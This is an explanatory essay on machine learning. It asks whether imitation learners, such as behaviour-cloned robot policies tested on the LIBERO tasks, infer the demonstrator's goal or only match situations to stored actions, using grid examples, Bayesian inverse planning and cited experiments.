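# Testing whether an imitation learner has inferred a goal or memorized which action goes with which situation

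## Why good imitation on familiar tasks leaves the question open

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns to act by copying recorded behaviour. The system is called the imitation learner, or imitator, and whoever produced the recordings is the demonstrator, such as a person steering a robot arm by remote control, a chess player, or a planning program that searches for good moves. Engineers use imitation learning when a task is easier to show than to specify. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), gives two of the usual reasons for using it. A reward function that captures what the designer wants is hard to write down, and a robot learning by trial and error may do something costly or unsafe.

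Demonstrators usually pursue a goal, and there are two possible explanations for an imitator that performs well. On the inverse-planning account, it has inferred the goal that best explains the demonstrations and acts as a planner with that goal would. The pattern-matching account is that it chooses actions based on how closely its situation resembles the demonstrated ones, without using the demonstrator's goal.

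In the textbook's example, an expert drives across a city as quickly as possible. A learner that copies the expert's actions learns rules such as "turn right at this junction", which don't help at a junction the expert never visited. A learner that infers the expert's preferences, say for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, can plan a good route through streets that weren't in the demonstrations. On the expert's own routes, though, the two learners may drive identically.

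### Behaviour cloning

The most direct way to build an imitator is behaviour cloning, which treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. The engineer collects demonstrations, chooses a model with adjustable parameters, and tunes those parameters until the model predicts the demonstrator's action from what the demonstrator could observe. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, write the training loss (the quantity that training makes as small as possible) as

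$$\mathcal{L}_{BC}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(h,g,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid h, g)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations. Each entry holds the observations up to some moment ($h$), the task ($g$), such as a written instruction, and the action the demonstrator then took ($a$). The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the imitator's rule for choosing actions, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid h, g)$ is the probability it gives to the recorded action. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all entries. The penalty for each entry is larger when the policy gives the recorded action a lower probability. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0 for a probability of 1, about 0.69 for a probability of one half, and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

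The formula has no term for outcomes, so the demonstrator's goal and whether they reached it affect the loss only through the recorded actions. The loss is also averaged only over recorded situations, so it does not directly constrain the policy in any others. This can lead to what roboticists call covariate shift, in which small errors carry the imitator into situations the demonstrator never met, where further errors become more likely and accumulate. An imitator can therefore fail in a new situation simply because the situation is new, regardless of what it has learned about the goal.

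### Three policies with the same training loss

Suppose a demonstrator always starts in the bottom left square of a three-by-three grid, a cup always stands in the top right square, and every demonstration goes right, right, up, up. An imitator could end up with any of these three policies. "Replay these moves" makes the four moves in order and ignores the grid. "Go to the top right" plans a shortest path to that corner. "Go to the cup" plans a shortest path to wherever the cup stands.

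The three policies fit the demonstrations equally well only if the planners break ties the way the demonstrator does. Six shortest paths lead from the bottom left to the top right of this grid, and the demonstrator always takes the same one, moving right twice and then up twice. A planner that broke ties at random would give probability one half to each move right and probability 1 to each move up, for an average loss of about 0.35, while replay would have a loss of zero. If the planners also move sideways before moving up, all three policies give probability 1 to every recorded action and have a loss of exactly zero, so training error cannot distinguish them.

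A thousand more demonstrations of the same kind would not help, since they would repeat the same four moves. Measuring error on held-back demonstrations, the usual guard against memorization, does not help either, because those runs also go right, right, up, up. What an imitator learns in such a case depends on what its architecture and training procedure favour, which the loss does not measure.

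The same difficulty arises in reinforcement learning, where the learner does receive a reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that searches a maze for cheese. The cheese usually lies in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" call for the same behaviour in most mazes. The paper calls a maze non-distinguishing when every policy that is optimal for the substitute goal is also optimal for the true one. The demonstrated grid is non-distinguishing in this sense for "go to the top right" and "go to the cup".

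Their first theorem concerns training sets that contain a few exceptions. It assumes that rewards are scaled so that the total return always lies between 0 and 1, and that training finds some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return. If distinguishing mazes make up at most $\varepsilon$ of training, a policy that pursues the substitute goal everywhere can meet that standard, because it loses at most $\varepsilon$ in average return. The theorem proves that training can produce such a policy but does not establish how often this happens. A similar worry applies to behaviour cloning, because its loss is also an average. A few demonstrations with the cup elsewhere may change the loss very little, and a large network might store them as special cases.

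### Changes that test the goal and changes that do not

Because the demonstrations cannot separate the three policies, a tester has to change the situation and watch what the imitator does. The tester can make two kinds of change. A nuisance change leaves the correct action the same. For example, if the tester repaints the red cup blue, the demonstrator would still go right, right, up, up. A counterfactual change makes a different action correct. If the tester moves the cup to the top left square, for instance, the shortest path becomes up, up.

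| Scene | Replay these moves | Go to the top right | Go to the cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| As demonstrated | right, right, up, up | right, right, up, up | right, right, up, up |
| Cup repainted | right, right, up, up | right, right, up, up | right, right, up, up |
| Cup moved to the top left | right, right, up, up | right, right, up, up | up, up |
| Bottom right square blocked | right, bump, up, up | right, up, right, up | right, up, right, up |

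After the repainting, all three policies still succeed, including the one that ignores the cup. Success after an irrelevant change is good evidence that the imitator tolerates such variation, which matters a great deal in practice, but both accounts predict it. Failure is hardly more informative, because an imitator that pursues cups may not recognize a blue one. The two accounts predict different actions only when the change alters which action is right.

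A single change to the task rarely separates all three explanations. If the cup is moved, a learner whose goal is the cup will follow it, but a learner replaying memorized actions and one whose goal is the top right corner will still behave alike. If the bottom right square is blocked, the replaying learner bumps into the obstacle and ends one square short, but learners aiming for the corner and for the cup still end in the same place.

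Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, give the distinction a formal mark. Let $s$ be the original scene and $\ell$ the original instruction, let $s'$ and $\ell'$ be the same two things after the change, and let $a^\star(s,\ell)$ be the action that the task requires. Then

$$\Delta_a = \mathbf{1}\left[a^\star(s',\ell') \neq a^\star(s,\ell)\right]$$

equals 1 when the required action has changed and 0 when it has not. Nuisance changes have $\Delta_a = 0$ and counterfactual changes have $\Delta_a = 1$. The required action covers the target, the goal and where things stand, and leaves out incidental differences in execution, so a slightly different curve of the arm towards the same bowl does not count as a change. Chen and colleagues argue for reporting the two kinds of test separately, since a single robustness score that averages over both can hide a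 failure confined to the second.

The mark depends on $a^\star$, which depends on the goal. If the demonstrator's goal was the cup, moving the cup is a counterfactual change. If the goal was the top right corner, moving the cup is a nuisance, and an imitator that still goes to the corner is correct. The tester therefore has to know the goal from a source other than the demonstrations under test.

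### Goal given and goal inferred

In some experiments the tester states the goal. If the imitator is told "go to the cup" and walks to an empty corner, it has clearly made a mistake. In other experiments the imitator has to infer the goal from behaviour. It is then less clear whether walking to the corner is a mistake, because "the top right corner" is a reasonable guess at what the demonstrator wanted, given the grid used in the demonstrations.

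This ambiguity also affects methods that look for goals explicitly. Inverse reinforcement learning, the main alternative to behaviour cloning, tries to recover a reward function from the demonstrations and then optimizes it. Gammelli and colleagues explain that many reward functions fit any given set of demonstrations. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because it makes every policy optimal. Bayesian goal inference assigns probabilities to the candidate goals, but on this grid the moves alone don't favour the cup over the corner. A fair test of whether an imitator infers goals therefore needs demonstrations varied enough to identify one goal, for instance several with the cup in different squares.

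Most of the evidence comes from three kinds of learner, which differ in how much of the goal they are given. Robot policies that follow instructions are given the most. The instruction is part of their input, as $g$ in the formula, so a test can change the stated goal directly and see whether the movements follow. However, the policy may not use the instruction as a goal, because the words may serve only as a label that triggers a stored routine.

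Chess networks are an intermediate case. A network trained to predict the moves in recorded games learns from data with a single unstated goal, winning by checkmate. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) examines one such network, a purely behaviour-cloned transformer (the type of neural network that also underlies language models). Because the goal never varies, $g$ drops out of the formula, and the data never show the network what changes when the goal does. Testers usually keep the goal fixed and choose positions where the move suggested by similar familiar games differs from the move needed to win.

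Models that watch a simulated agent and predict its next move are at the "inferred" end. The agents have different goals, and the model sees only their moves. Suppose the grid holds a cup in the top right square and a ball in the top left, and the agent starts at the bottom left. A first step up fits either goal. A first step right rules out the ball if the agent takes shortest paths, so a model that has inferred the goal should then predict moves towards the cup. This kind comes closest of the three to the literal question of whether a learner infers a goal. But it only predicts what another agent will do, so a good result does not by itself show that the model could pursue the goal.

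### Vision-language-action models and the LIBERO tasks

Most of the recent robot experiments use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Developers typically start from a large network already trained on images and text, add a component that generates actions, and train the combined model on large collections of robot recordings. They then fine-tune it, training it further on demonstrations of the particular tasks they care about. Almost all of this training on robot data is imitation.

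The most common testing ground is LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built it to study lifelong learning, that is, how a robot that learns tasks one after another reuses old skills and keeps them. They supplied 50 human demonstrations per task, recorded by people who steered the simulated arm by hand, and sorted the tasks into suites:

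- Spatial has ten tasks that all ask for a bowl on a plate, with two identical bowls that differ only in where they stand.
- Object has ten tasks, each with a different thing to pick up and place.
- Goal has ten tasks that share the same objects in the same arrangement and differ only in what the robot should do with them.
- LIBERO-100 mixes all these differences, and splits into 90 short tasks and the ten longer ones known as Long.

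Developers of vision-language-action models commonly fine-tune on LIBERO's demonstrations and then test on the same tasks, though its designers intended a different use. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *LIBERO-PRO* that these tests keep the same instruction, background, objects and success condition as training, and only shift the objects' starting positions slightly.

The tests nearly repeat the demonstrations but don't match them exactly. *HINT-WAM* (2026), a paper on robot training, notes that LIBERO generated the test positions for the 90 short tasks separately from the demonstrations. A policy partway through the paper's training procedure succeeded in 78.9% of runs from those fixed positions and in 80.9% of 1,800 runs from fresh random ones. If it had memorized the test positions, it should have done better on them. This rules out the crudest kind of memorization, but a policy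 that stored one routine per task and used the camera to correct its aim would also cope with small shifts.

LIBERO's training data have much the same defect as the grid. Chen and colleagues observe that the instruction alone is usually enough to identify the task, and that outside the Goal suite the scene layout is enough too. The demonstrations for each instruction also use similar movements, so a policy can fit them by associating familiar cues with familiar movements.

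*How Much of Your VLA is kNN* (Grachev, LaRocque and Moured, 2026) shows how well a program can do on the standard tests by copying stored actions, without training a policy. At each step, the program searched 1,693 stored demonstrations for the moments most similar to the present one, comparing images, the instruction and the position of the arm, among other things. It then carried out a weighted average of the movements that had followed those moments. It succeeded in 91.7% of 2,000 runs across the Spatial, Object, Goal and Long suites. The best of the nine vision-language-action models tested on the same tasks reached 97.7%.

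## The case that imitators learn a mapping from situations to actions

On the pattern-matching account, behaviour cloning can reach a very low loss by linking familiar cues to familiar movements. In many sets of demonstrations, the loss does not favour a policy that does more than this. The account is compatible with imitators being sophisticated and working well.

### When a single cue identifies the task

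Information theory has a measure for how much a cue reveals. The conditional entropy $H(T \mid x)$ is the uncertainty about the task $T$ that remains after one observes the cue $x$. It is zero if the cue settles the task. If ten tasks are equally common and the cue gives no hint, it is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. In this notation, the observation by Chen and colleagues that either cue usually identifies a LIBERO task becomes

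$$H(T \mid \ell) \approx 0, \qquad H(T \mid s) \approx 0$$

where $\ell$ is the instruction and $s$ the scene. The second relation fails only in the Goal suite, whose tasks share one scene. Wherever a relation holds, a policy that relies on that cue alone can reach a low loss.

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran three vision-language-action models on LIBERO with the instruction removed, to test how well a policy can perform from the scene alone. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 98.2% of runs on the Object suite and 69.1% across four suites, and $\pi_{0.5}$ averaged 51.7%. On the Goal suite, these two models fell to 10.0% and 10.2%, about what a policy would score by always performing one of the ten tasks. The third model, $\pi_0$, succeeded in only 18.5% of runs overall, so models differ a good deal in how well they perform without an instruction.

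### A lookup policy and a grounded policy

Chen and colleagues contrast two idealized policies that can both fit data of this kind. A grounded policy uses the instruction to find something in the present scene:

$$\pi_{\text{ground}}(a \mid s, \ell) = \pi(a \mid z), \qquad z = g(s, r(\ell))$$

Here $r(\ell)$ is what the instruction refers to, such as the cup, and $z$ is that thing as it stands in the current scene, including its position. A lookup policy uses the instruction to choose among behaviours it already has:

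$$\pi_{\text{lookup}}(a \mid s, \ell) = \pi(a \mid k), \qquad k = \arg\min_j \, d\left(f(\ell), f(\ell_j)\right)$$

The function $f$ turns an instruction into a list of numbers, and $d$ measures the distance between two such lists. The key $k$ is the index of the demonstrated instruction nearest to the given one. The scene does not appear on the right-hand side.

Suppose every demonstration carried the instruction "go to the cup", the cup always stood in the top right, and the tester now moves it to the top left. The grounded policy finds the cup in its new place and goes up, up. The lookup policy chooses its actions by the instruction, which has not changed, so it still goes right, right, up, up. New wording causes a different problem. Every instruction, even nonsense, has a nearest neighbour among the demonstrated ones, so a lookup policy always has a behaviour to carry out. If it was trained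 on "put the bowl on the plate" and the tester asks for the bowl on the napkin, it may put the bowl on the plate without hesitating.

The lookup formula is a simplification, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. In real policies, the internal states that encode the task depend on the images as well as the words. Chen and colleagues use "retrieval-like" to describe behaviour that matches a demonstration, and they do not claim that the network contains a literal table.

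### Why the best fit need not depend on the scene

Chen and colleagues then show that the training objective permits such a policy. The two models they study, $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T-N1.7, use flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise into an action. The network learns which direction to move at each point between noise and action. At run time, it starts from fresh noise and follows those directions.

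Let $a$ be a recorded trajectory, $a_0$ a sample of noise of the same size, and $t$ a number between 0 and 1. Training mixes the two,

$$a_t = (1-t)\,a_0 + t\,a$$

and penalizes the squared difference between the network's predicted velocity and $a - a_0$. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the conditional average, so the best possible velocity is

$$v^* = \mathbb{E}[\,a - a_0 \mid a_t, t, s, \ell\,]$$

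The scene and the instruction affect this average only through what they reveal about $a$. If the key $k$ already nearly determines the recorded trajectory, the average barely changes when $k$ replaces both of them:

$$v^* \approx \mathbb{E}[\,a - a_0 \mid a_t, t, k\,]$$

Suppose, as an extreme case, that all demonstrations of an instruction follow exactly one trajectory $\tau$. Solving the mixing equation for the noise gives a best velocity of $(\tau - a_t)/(1-t)$, which achieves zero loss without depending on the scene. By the same reasoning, wherever the scene determines the task, the learner can look up the trajectory from the scene instead of the instruction.

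Real demonstrations vary a little because the objects start in slightly different places. These differences can be predicted from the camera images but not from the instruction, so a policy that uses the images for fine adjustment gets a lower loss than one that ignores them. The objective therefore favors policies that use vision for the details of a movement, but does little to favor those that use it to choose the movement.

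All this shows only that a policy of this kind can fit the data. It does not show that training will produce one. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, offer a reason why it might. They separate the factors that determine the right action, such as the instruction and the objects' positions, from irrelevant ones, such as the camera's viewpoint. If the two kinds of factor go together in the training data, a network can use the irrelevant ones as a shortcut. For a collection made of two equally large datasets that have no viewpoint and no task setting in common, the strength of this association is

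$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

where $u$ stands for the relevant factors, $v$ for the irrelevant ones, and $C$ is the sum of the entropies of $u$ and $v$ within each dataset. The measure runs from 0, when the factors are independent, to 1, when each determines the other. With one viewpoint and one task in each dataset, $C$ is 0 and the association is perfect. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common object positions in each, every entropy is 2 bits, $C$ is 8, and the association falls to one third.

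The formula describes associations in the data, but a network need not use all of them. Xing and colleagues conjecture that networks learn simple patterns first and rely on the features that vary most. In the large pooled robot collection they examined, images differ more between component datasets than instructions do, which would favour choosing actions by the scene rather than the instruction. They also fine-tuned $\pi_0$ on one instruction filmed from one viewpoint and a second instruction filmed from another. When they gave it the second instruction from the first viewpoint, the robot carried out the first instruction.

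### Four versions of the account

Researchers who favour the pattern-matching account describe it in different words, and those words cover at least four different policies. A slightly richer grid separates them. Suppose the demonstrator worked in two three-by-three grids and always started at the bottom left. On the grey floor the cup always stood in the top right, and the moves were right, right, up, up. On the blue floor it always stood in the top left, and the moves were up, up. Objects do not block the way. The four policies are:

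- Replay: carry out one fixed list of moves, here right, right, up, up, whatever the scene.
- Scene-keyed behaviour: carry out the list of moves that went with this floor colour.
- Selection with tracking: choose the familiar routine that goes with the floor colour, head for the place where it usually ends, and adjust the last steps to any object within one square of that place.
- Rule of thumb: go to the nearest object by a shortest path.

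| Situation | Replay | Scene-keyed | Selection with tracking | Nearest object | Planner whose goal is the cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey floor, cup top right (demonstrated) | right, right, up, up | right, right, up, up | right, right, up, up | right, right, up, up | right, right, up, up |
| Blue floor, cup top left (demonstrated) | right, right, up, up | up, up | up, up | up, up | up, up |
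| Grey floor, cup one square below its usual place | right, right, up, up | right, right, up, up | right, right, up | right, right, up | right, right, up |
| Grey floor, cup top left | right, right, up, up | right, right, up, up | right, right, up, up | up, up | up, up |
| Grey floor, cup top left, ball just right of the start | right, right, up, up | right, right, up, up | right, right, up, up | right | up, up |

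If a tester moves the cup down one square and the imitator follows it, that rules out replay and scene-keyed behaviour. Selection with tracking and heading for whatever is nearest would both pass this test, though neither uses the demonstrator's goal. If the imitator goes up twice when the cup moves to the top left, that rules out selection with tracking too, but the imitator may still be heading for whatever is nearest.

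In the replay version of this case, a policy repeats memorized actions regardless of what it sees. Zhou and colleagues come closest to this view when they write of "rote memorization of action sequences and environment layouts". In one of their trials, they removed the bottle of salad dressing from the scene, and the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle had stood. But results in *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) count against replay as a general description. Fei, Wang and colleagues blacked out all the camera images, and success fell to nearly zero, which would not have happened if the policies ignored their input. When they blacked out only the fixed camera and left the one on the robot's wrist, three models still succeeded in 43.0% to 67.3% of runs, so at least some of these policies use close-up images.

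**Scene-keyed behaviour.** Fei and colleagues call the models "visual pattern matchers" that map scene configurations to predetermined action sequences. When they asked for the butter in a scene where the training task was to pick up the alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. Fang and colleagues speak of "vision shortcuts" and explain them with Bayes' rule:

$$P(a \mid o, l) \propto P(a \mid o)\,P(l \mid a, o)$$

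The first factor is how likely an action is given the image $o$ alone, and the second is how well the instruction $l$ fits that action. A scene usually allows many tasks, but demonstrators record only a few. Fine-tuning can therefore concentrate the first factor so heavily on the actions for those few tasks that the instruction no longer changes which action is chosen.

A scene-keyed policy can also go wrong when the right action has not changed. If the tester paints the grey floor blue and leaves the cup in the top right, the policy moves up twice. This failure is more informative than erratic movement because the policy has switched to a routine from another demonstrated situation.

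**Selection with tracking.** Chen and colleagues propose "instruction-action binding", in which the instruction selects a familiar family of trajectories and visual feedback adapts the movement to the scene. They tested the two parts separately on the Object suite. When they moved the target by 10 cm, $\pi_{0.5}$ usually followed it. They then put a different object in the target's usual place and shifted it by 10 cm, far enough that a fixed trajectory would have missed it. In all nine trials the arm tracked the displaced object and picked it up, though the instruction was still to pick up the original target.

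Chen and colleagues also disagree with Fei and colleagues' conclusion that most models largely ignore the instruction. They found that changing the instruction on the Goal suite often made $\pi_{0.5}$ perform a different demonstrated task. The entropy argument is consistent with both findings, because the scene is enough to identify the task in the Object suite, while only the instruction can identify it in the Goal suite.

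In one version of this account, the imitator has learned a rule of thumb, such as heading for the nearest object. This version has received the least attention in the robot literature. The closest finding is from Fang and colleagues, who observed that policies often select objects that appeared frequently in training, whatever the instruction. The rule-of-thumb version is also the hardest to refute, because a policy that heads for the nearest object can follow a moved cup anywhere in the grid and might even find a way around obstacles. Only a scene in which another object is nearer than the cup can distinguish it from a policy whose goal is the cup. The pattern-matching account is close to the goal-inference account here, since a policy that plans a route to the nearest object does pursue a goal, though not the demonstrator's.

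### Generalization to new inputs

Robots can cope with inputs that were not in their training data while producing hardly any new movements. This weakens the objection that neural networks must do more than memorize cases because they can handle new inputs.

In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a common type of robot policy that, like flow matching, turns noise into movements step by step. These policies typically have over 100 million adjustable parameters and learn from 50 to 200 demonstrations. The researchers trained one to grasp a cup, giving it one demonstration at each of 30 positions, and then placed the cup between those positions. The policy's movement closely matched one of the four nearest demonstrations, whereas a policy that generalized its actions should have blended them. Even when a picture of a cat or a dog replaced the view from the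 fixed camera, the policy produced a movement from its training data.

Their explanation is that such policies "essentially memorize an action lookup table". The policy finds the training image closest to what the cameras show and recalls the movement that went with it. Repeating this with new images lets the robot react to change without producing new movements. To support this, they built an explicit lookup table with a trained image encoder. On their small dataset, it performed comparably to the original policy with 0.34% of the computing time per decision. The success of the stored-demonstration program that Grachev and colleagues ran on LIBERO also supports this explanation, although that program averages several stored movements and so can produce new ones.

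He and colleagues tested only small datasets, and they expect that policies trained on much more data may generalize their actions. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality* supports both points.

*Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) finds that policies trained on datasets of the usual size memorize their training data, or come close to it. But with enough data, its policies could reach a low error by departing from the recorded actions and generalizing across situations.

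This kind of generalization is consistent with the pattern-matching account, because much of it is interpolation, where the new situation and the action it requires both lie between demonstrated ones. Suppose the demonstrations show a cup 10 cm away and a cup 20 cm away, with a reach to match each. A network that reaches 15 cm for a cup at 15 cm has handled a new input correctly, but a smooth curve through the recorded points would give the same result without having a goal. Fei and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues suggest that much of the success on standard robot tests is interpolation of this kind.

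Adapting to a changed requirement is harder, because a cue that always went with one behaviour now requires another. When the cup moves to the top left of the grey grid, the new case doesn't fall between any demonstrations on a grey floor, and the nearest ones all lead to the wrong corner. Combining tasks raises a similar difficulty. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that could put a bowl on a stove and turn the stove on, but failed when given one instruction to do both.

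This distinction makes the pattern-matching account harder to test. As demonstrations become more varied, more situations fall between recorded ones, and a mapping that is accurate across all of them behaves just as a planner with the right goal would. The account then makes a different prediction only for situations outside that range. To be testable there, it has to predict what kind of error the policy will make, not just that it will make one. The policy should either repeat a recognizable behaviour from the demonstrations or follow a simple cue that used to coincide with the goal.

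## The case that imitators infer the demonstrator's goal

On the inverse-planning account, a learner uses demonstrations as evidence about what the demonstrator wanted. Cognitive scientists formalized this idea mathematically to explain how people infer one another's goals. An ordinary behaviour-cloned network does not have this mathematics built in, so the case that it infers goals rests on an argument that training can lead it to the answers inverse planning would give.

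### From actions back to goals

Planning starts from a goal and produces actions. Inverse planning starts from the actions and works back to the goal that would have produced them. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, state this as Bayes' rule:

$$P(g \mid \text{actions}, E) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid g, E)\; P(g \mid E)$$

Here $g$ is a candidate goal and $E$ is the environment, including walls and objects. The prior, $P(g \mid E)$, is the probability of the goal before the agent moved. The likelihood, $P(\text{actions} \mid g, E)$, is the probability of the observed actions if the agent had that goal. An observer multiplies the prior and likelihood for every candidate goal and rescales the products to sum to 1. The result is the posterior, the probability of each goal given the behaviour.

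The likelihood requires a model of how agents act. Baker and colleagues assume that an agent usually, but not always, takes the best action. The agent chooses each available action with probability proportional to $\exp(-\beta \times \text{cost})$, where cost is the expected cost of reaching the goal if it takes that action. When $\beta$ is 0, the agent moves at random, and when $\beta$ is large, it almost always takes the lowest-cost route. Without this allowance for error, a single detour could rule out the true goal.

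Once the observer has a posterior, it can predict what the agent will do somewhere else. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, average over the goals the agent might have:

$$P(a \mid h, E') = \sum_g P(a \mid g, E')\; P(g \mid h)$$

In this simplified notation, $h$ is the agent's earlier behaviour, $E'$ is a new environment and $a$ is an action there. The goal carries over from the old environment, but the route does not. The paper contrasts this with methods that learn which action goes with which situation for each goal. These methods can recognize a goal and predict moves in a fixed environment, but their stored actions do not adapt when the environment changes.

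### A worked example

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor, with object A five squares to its left and object B five squares to its right. The agent can only step left or right. An observer considers A and B equally likely goals and assumes that the agent chooses each step with probability proportional to $\exp(-d)$, where $d$ is the distance to its goal after the step.

If the goal is A, a step left leaves four squares to go and a step right leaves six, so

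$$P(\text{left} \mid A) = \frac{e^{-4}}{e^{-4} + e^{-6}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2}} \approx 0.88$$

If the goal is B, the probability of a step left is 0.12. The agent now steps left twice. The same calculation applies to the second step, because only the difference in distance matters:

$$P(A \mid \text{left, left}) = \frac{0.88^2}{0.88^2 + 0.12^2} \approx 0.98$$

The tester then swaps the two objects, so that A is on the right, and returns the agent to the middle. The learner that infers a goal now predicts a step right with probability $0.98 \times 0.88 + 0.02 \times 0.12 \approx 0.87$. The learner that copies directions has seen only steps to the left, so it predicts a step left. Before the swap, both learners would have predicted a step left.

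The prior can change which goal the observer infers when there is little evidence. If the observer had initially thought B nine times as likely as A, one step left would raise the probability of A only to 0.45, and a second would raise it to 0.86.

Some behaviour gives no evidence about which goal the demonstrator has. If both objects had stood to the left, steps left would have been equally likely under either goal, and the posterior would have stayed at one half. If the tester then moved A alone to the right, the predicted chance of a step right would be $0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.5 \times 0.12 = 0.5$. Even an ideal inverse planner would have no basis for choosing a direction, so an imitator's failure to follow A would not show that it cannot infer goals.

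### How a network might do this without being told to

Behaviour cloning's average loss is lowest when the network's predicted probabilities equal the true frequencies of the demonstrators' actions, given the whole input. Suppose that the demonstrations come from many agents with different goals in many layouts, and that the input includes each agent's earlier moves. If an agent's past affects its next move only through its goal, the true frequency of that move is the sum over goals in the formula above. The best possible predictor must therefore make the same predictions as a Bayesian inverse planner, whatever its internal computation.

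In the corridor with the objects swapped, predicting a step right with probability 0.87 gives an average loss of 0.39. A policy that ignores the earlier moves and assigns each direction a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one that assigns 0.87 to the old direction has a loss of 1.77. If training contains many swapped corridors, it will strongly penalize copying the old direction.

The network can get the right answer without searching through possible plans. Each step towards A in the corridor multiplies the odds of A against B by $e^2$, or about 7.4, and each step towards B divides them by the same amount. A network only has to count steps towards each object and convert the difference into a probability. Real mazes are harder, because walls change the distances, but a network could still learn to approximate the planner's results. Researchers call this amortized inference. The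 system does the heavy computation during training, and afterwards each answer takes a single pass through the network.

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) showed that a trained network can infer an agent's goals without a built-in planner or Bayes' rule. The network watched an unfamiliar agent in past episodes and predicted its behaviour in a new grid. The simplest agents had no goals, only fixed probabilities of moving in each direction or staying put, and the network's predictions for them closely matched the exact Bayesian ones. In a further experiment, the agents planned routes towards objects they preferred, and the network learned to infer their goals from a few episodes. The design made the task easier, because a separate component summarized each agent's past and the network only had to predict the agents' actions, not act for them.

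*Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) builds goal inference into the learner by training a network to estimate the posterior over goals from a demonstration. The exact posterior depends on the average reward across all possible trajectories, because reaching a goal that almost any behaviour would satisfy is weak evidence of intent. That average is difficult to compute, so the network approximates the posterior directly.

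Ordinary imitation can also supply the likelihood. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) trains one imitation policy for each candidate goal, then picks the goal whose policy best matches the behaviour observed so far. The test used a nine-by-nine grid with six candidate goals and demonstrators that made needless turns. After 30% of the path, the behaviour-cloned version had an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy, where 1 is perfect) of 0.84, compared with 0.57 for a method built on policies trained to be optimal. However, the agent always started in the same square and the obstacle never moved, so each policy could have memorized which move goes with which square. A system can therefore identify a goal correctly and still be unable to pursue it in a new layout.

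### What the argument needs, and where narrow data break it

The argument applies to the best possible predictor, and a real imitator can differ from it for several reasons. One is that the imitator's input may contain no evidence about the goal. If a policy sees only the present moment and half the demonstrators in the corridor wanted A, it can do no better than give each direction probability one half. An instruction-following robot, by contrast, is told the goal, so the only question is whether its policy plans towards it. A chess network's goal never varies, so training could build it into the weights. The claim is then that sufficiently varied positions favour a network that looks for winning moves.

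Even when the input includes earlier behaviour, that behaviour may fit several goals. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023) simulated a robot whose goal was to help an animated cube of cheese reach a tile. In one animation the cheese reached its tile without help, so the robot's behaviour was just as consistent with indifference. The researchers then chose movements to reveal the relationship between the two characters, and viewers in one study were nine times as likely to identify it correctly. Demonstrators who simply act efficiently may not make their goals clear.

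A shortage of variety in the training data is more damaging, because the learner can then do well without inferring anything. If only 1% of the training corridors have the objects swapped, the average loss of a policy that always copies the old direction is only about 0.014 higher than the inverse planner's, and training may never close so small a gap.

The LIBERO robot tasks are close to this extreme. The instruction usually identifies the task, so nearly all the weight in the sum falls on one goal before the arm moves, and the demonstrations show the robot pursuing that goal in almost the same layout every time. Chen and colleagues argue that the remedy is to add demonstrations in which the same instruction requires a different action in a visibly different scene.

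Narrow data can also mislead a learner that does infer. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained separate networks on different populations of agents. In one population, each agent nearly always repeated a favourite action, and in another the agents chose more evenly. By Bayes' rule, an observer who sees an agent step left once should expect another step left with probability 0.96 in the first population and 0.25 in the second. When a network was tested on a population it had not trained on, it predicted badly, and its errors followed those of an exact Bayesian calculation with the wrong prior. A network trained on a mixture of populations learned to adjust its predictions to the kind of agent it was watching.

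The corridor also has only two possible goals. A kitchen or an office has a large or unlimited number, and *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) treats this as a central difficulty because an observer cannot score every candidate. The method of Elhadad and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming that the list of goals is short and fixed and that each demonstration is labelled with its goal.

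The loss also rewards predicting the demonstrator's mistakes. Even when an agent wants A, it steps away from A 12% of the time, and the best predictor reproduces those steps. It also reproduces habits. Elhadad and colleagues describe a person who always walks to the grocery store through a park, although another route is equally short. An observer who assumed that this person had no preference between the routes would misread the first few steps. So an imitator could infer the goal perfectly and still act less well than a planner pursuing that goal.

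Finally, a network might represent the goal without using it to choose actions. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports this pattern in robot policies. When the instruction changed to name another visible object, the policies usually still picked up the old target, even though their internal states contained information about the requested one. Evidence that a network encodes a goal is therefore weaker than evidence that it acts on one.

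### Evidence from human judgements

There is good evidence that inverse planning describes how people interpret behaviour, but it can be hard to tell planning from a rule of thumb. In one experiment, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of an agent moving through a simple maze and asked which of three marked places it was heading for. They compared people's ratings with the predictions of several planning models and of a rule that uses only the agent's latest move, picking the place it moved towards. The best planning model's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.97, and the rule's at 0.96.

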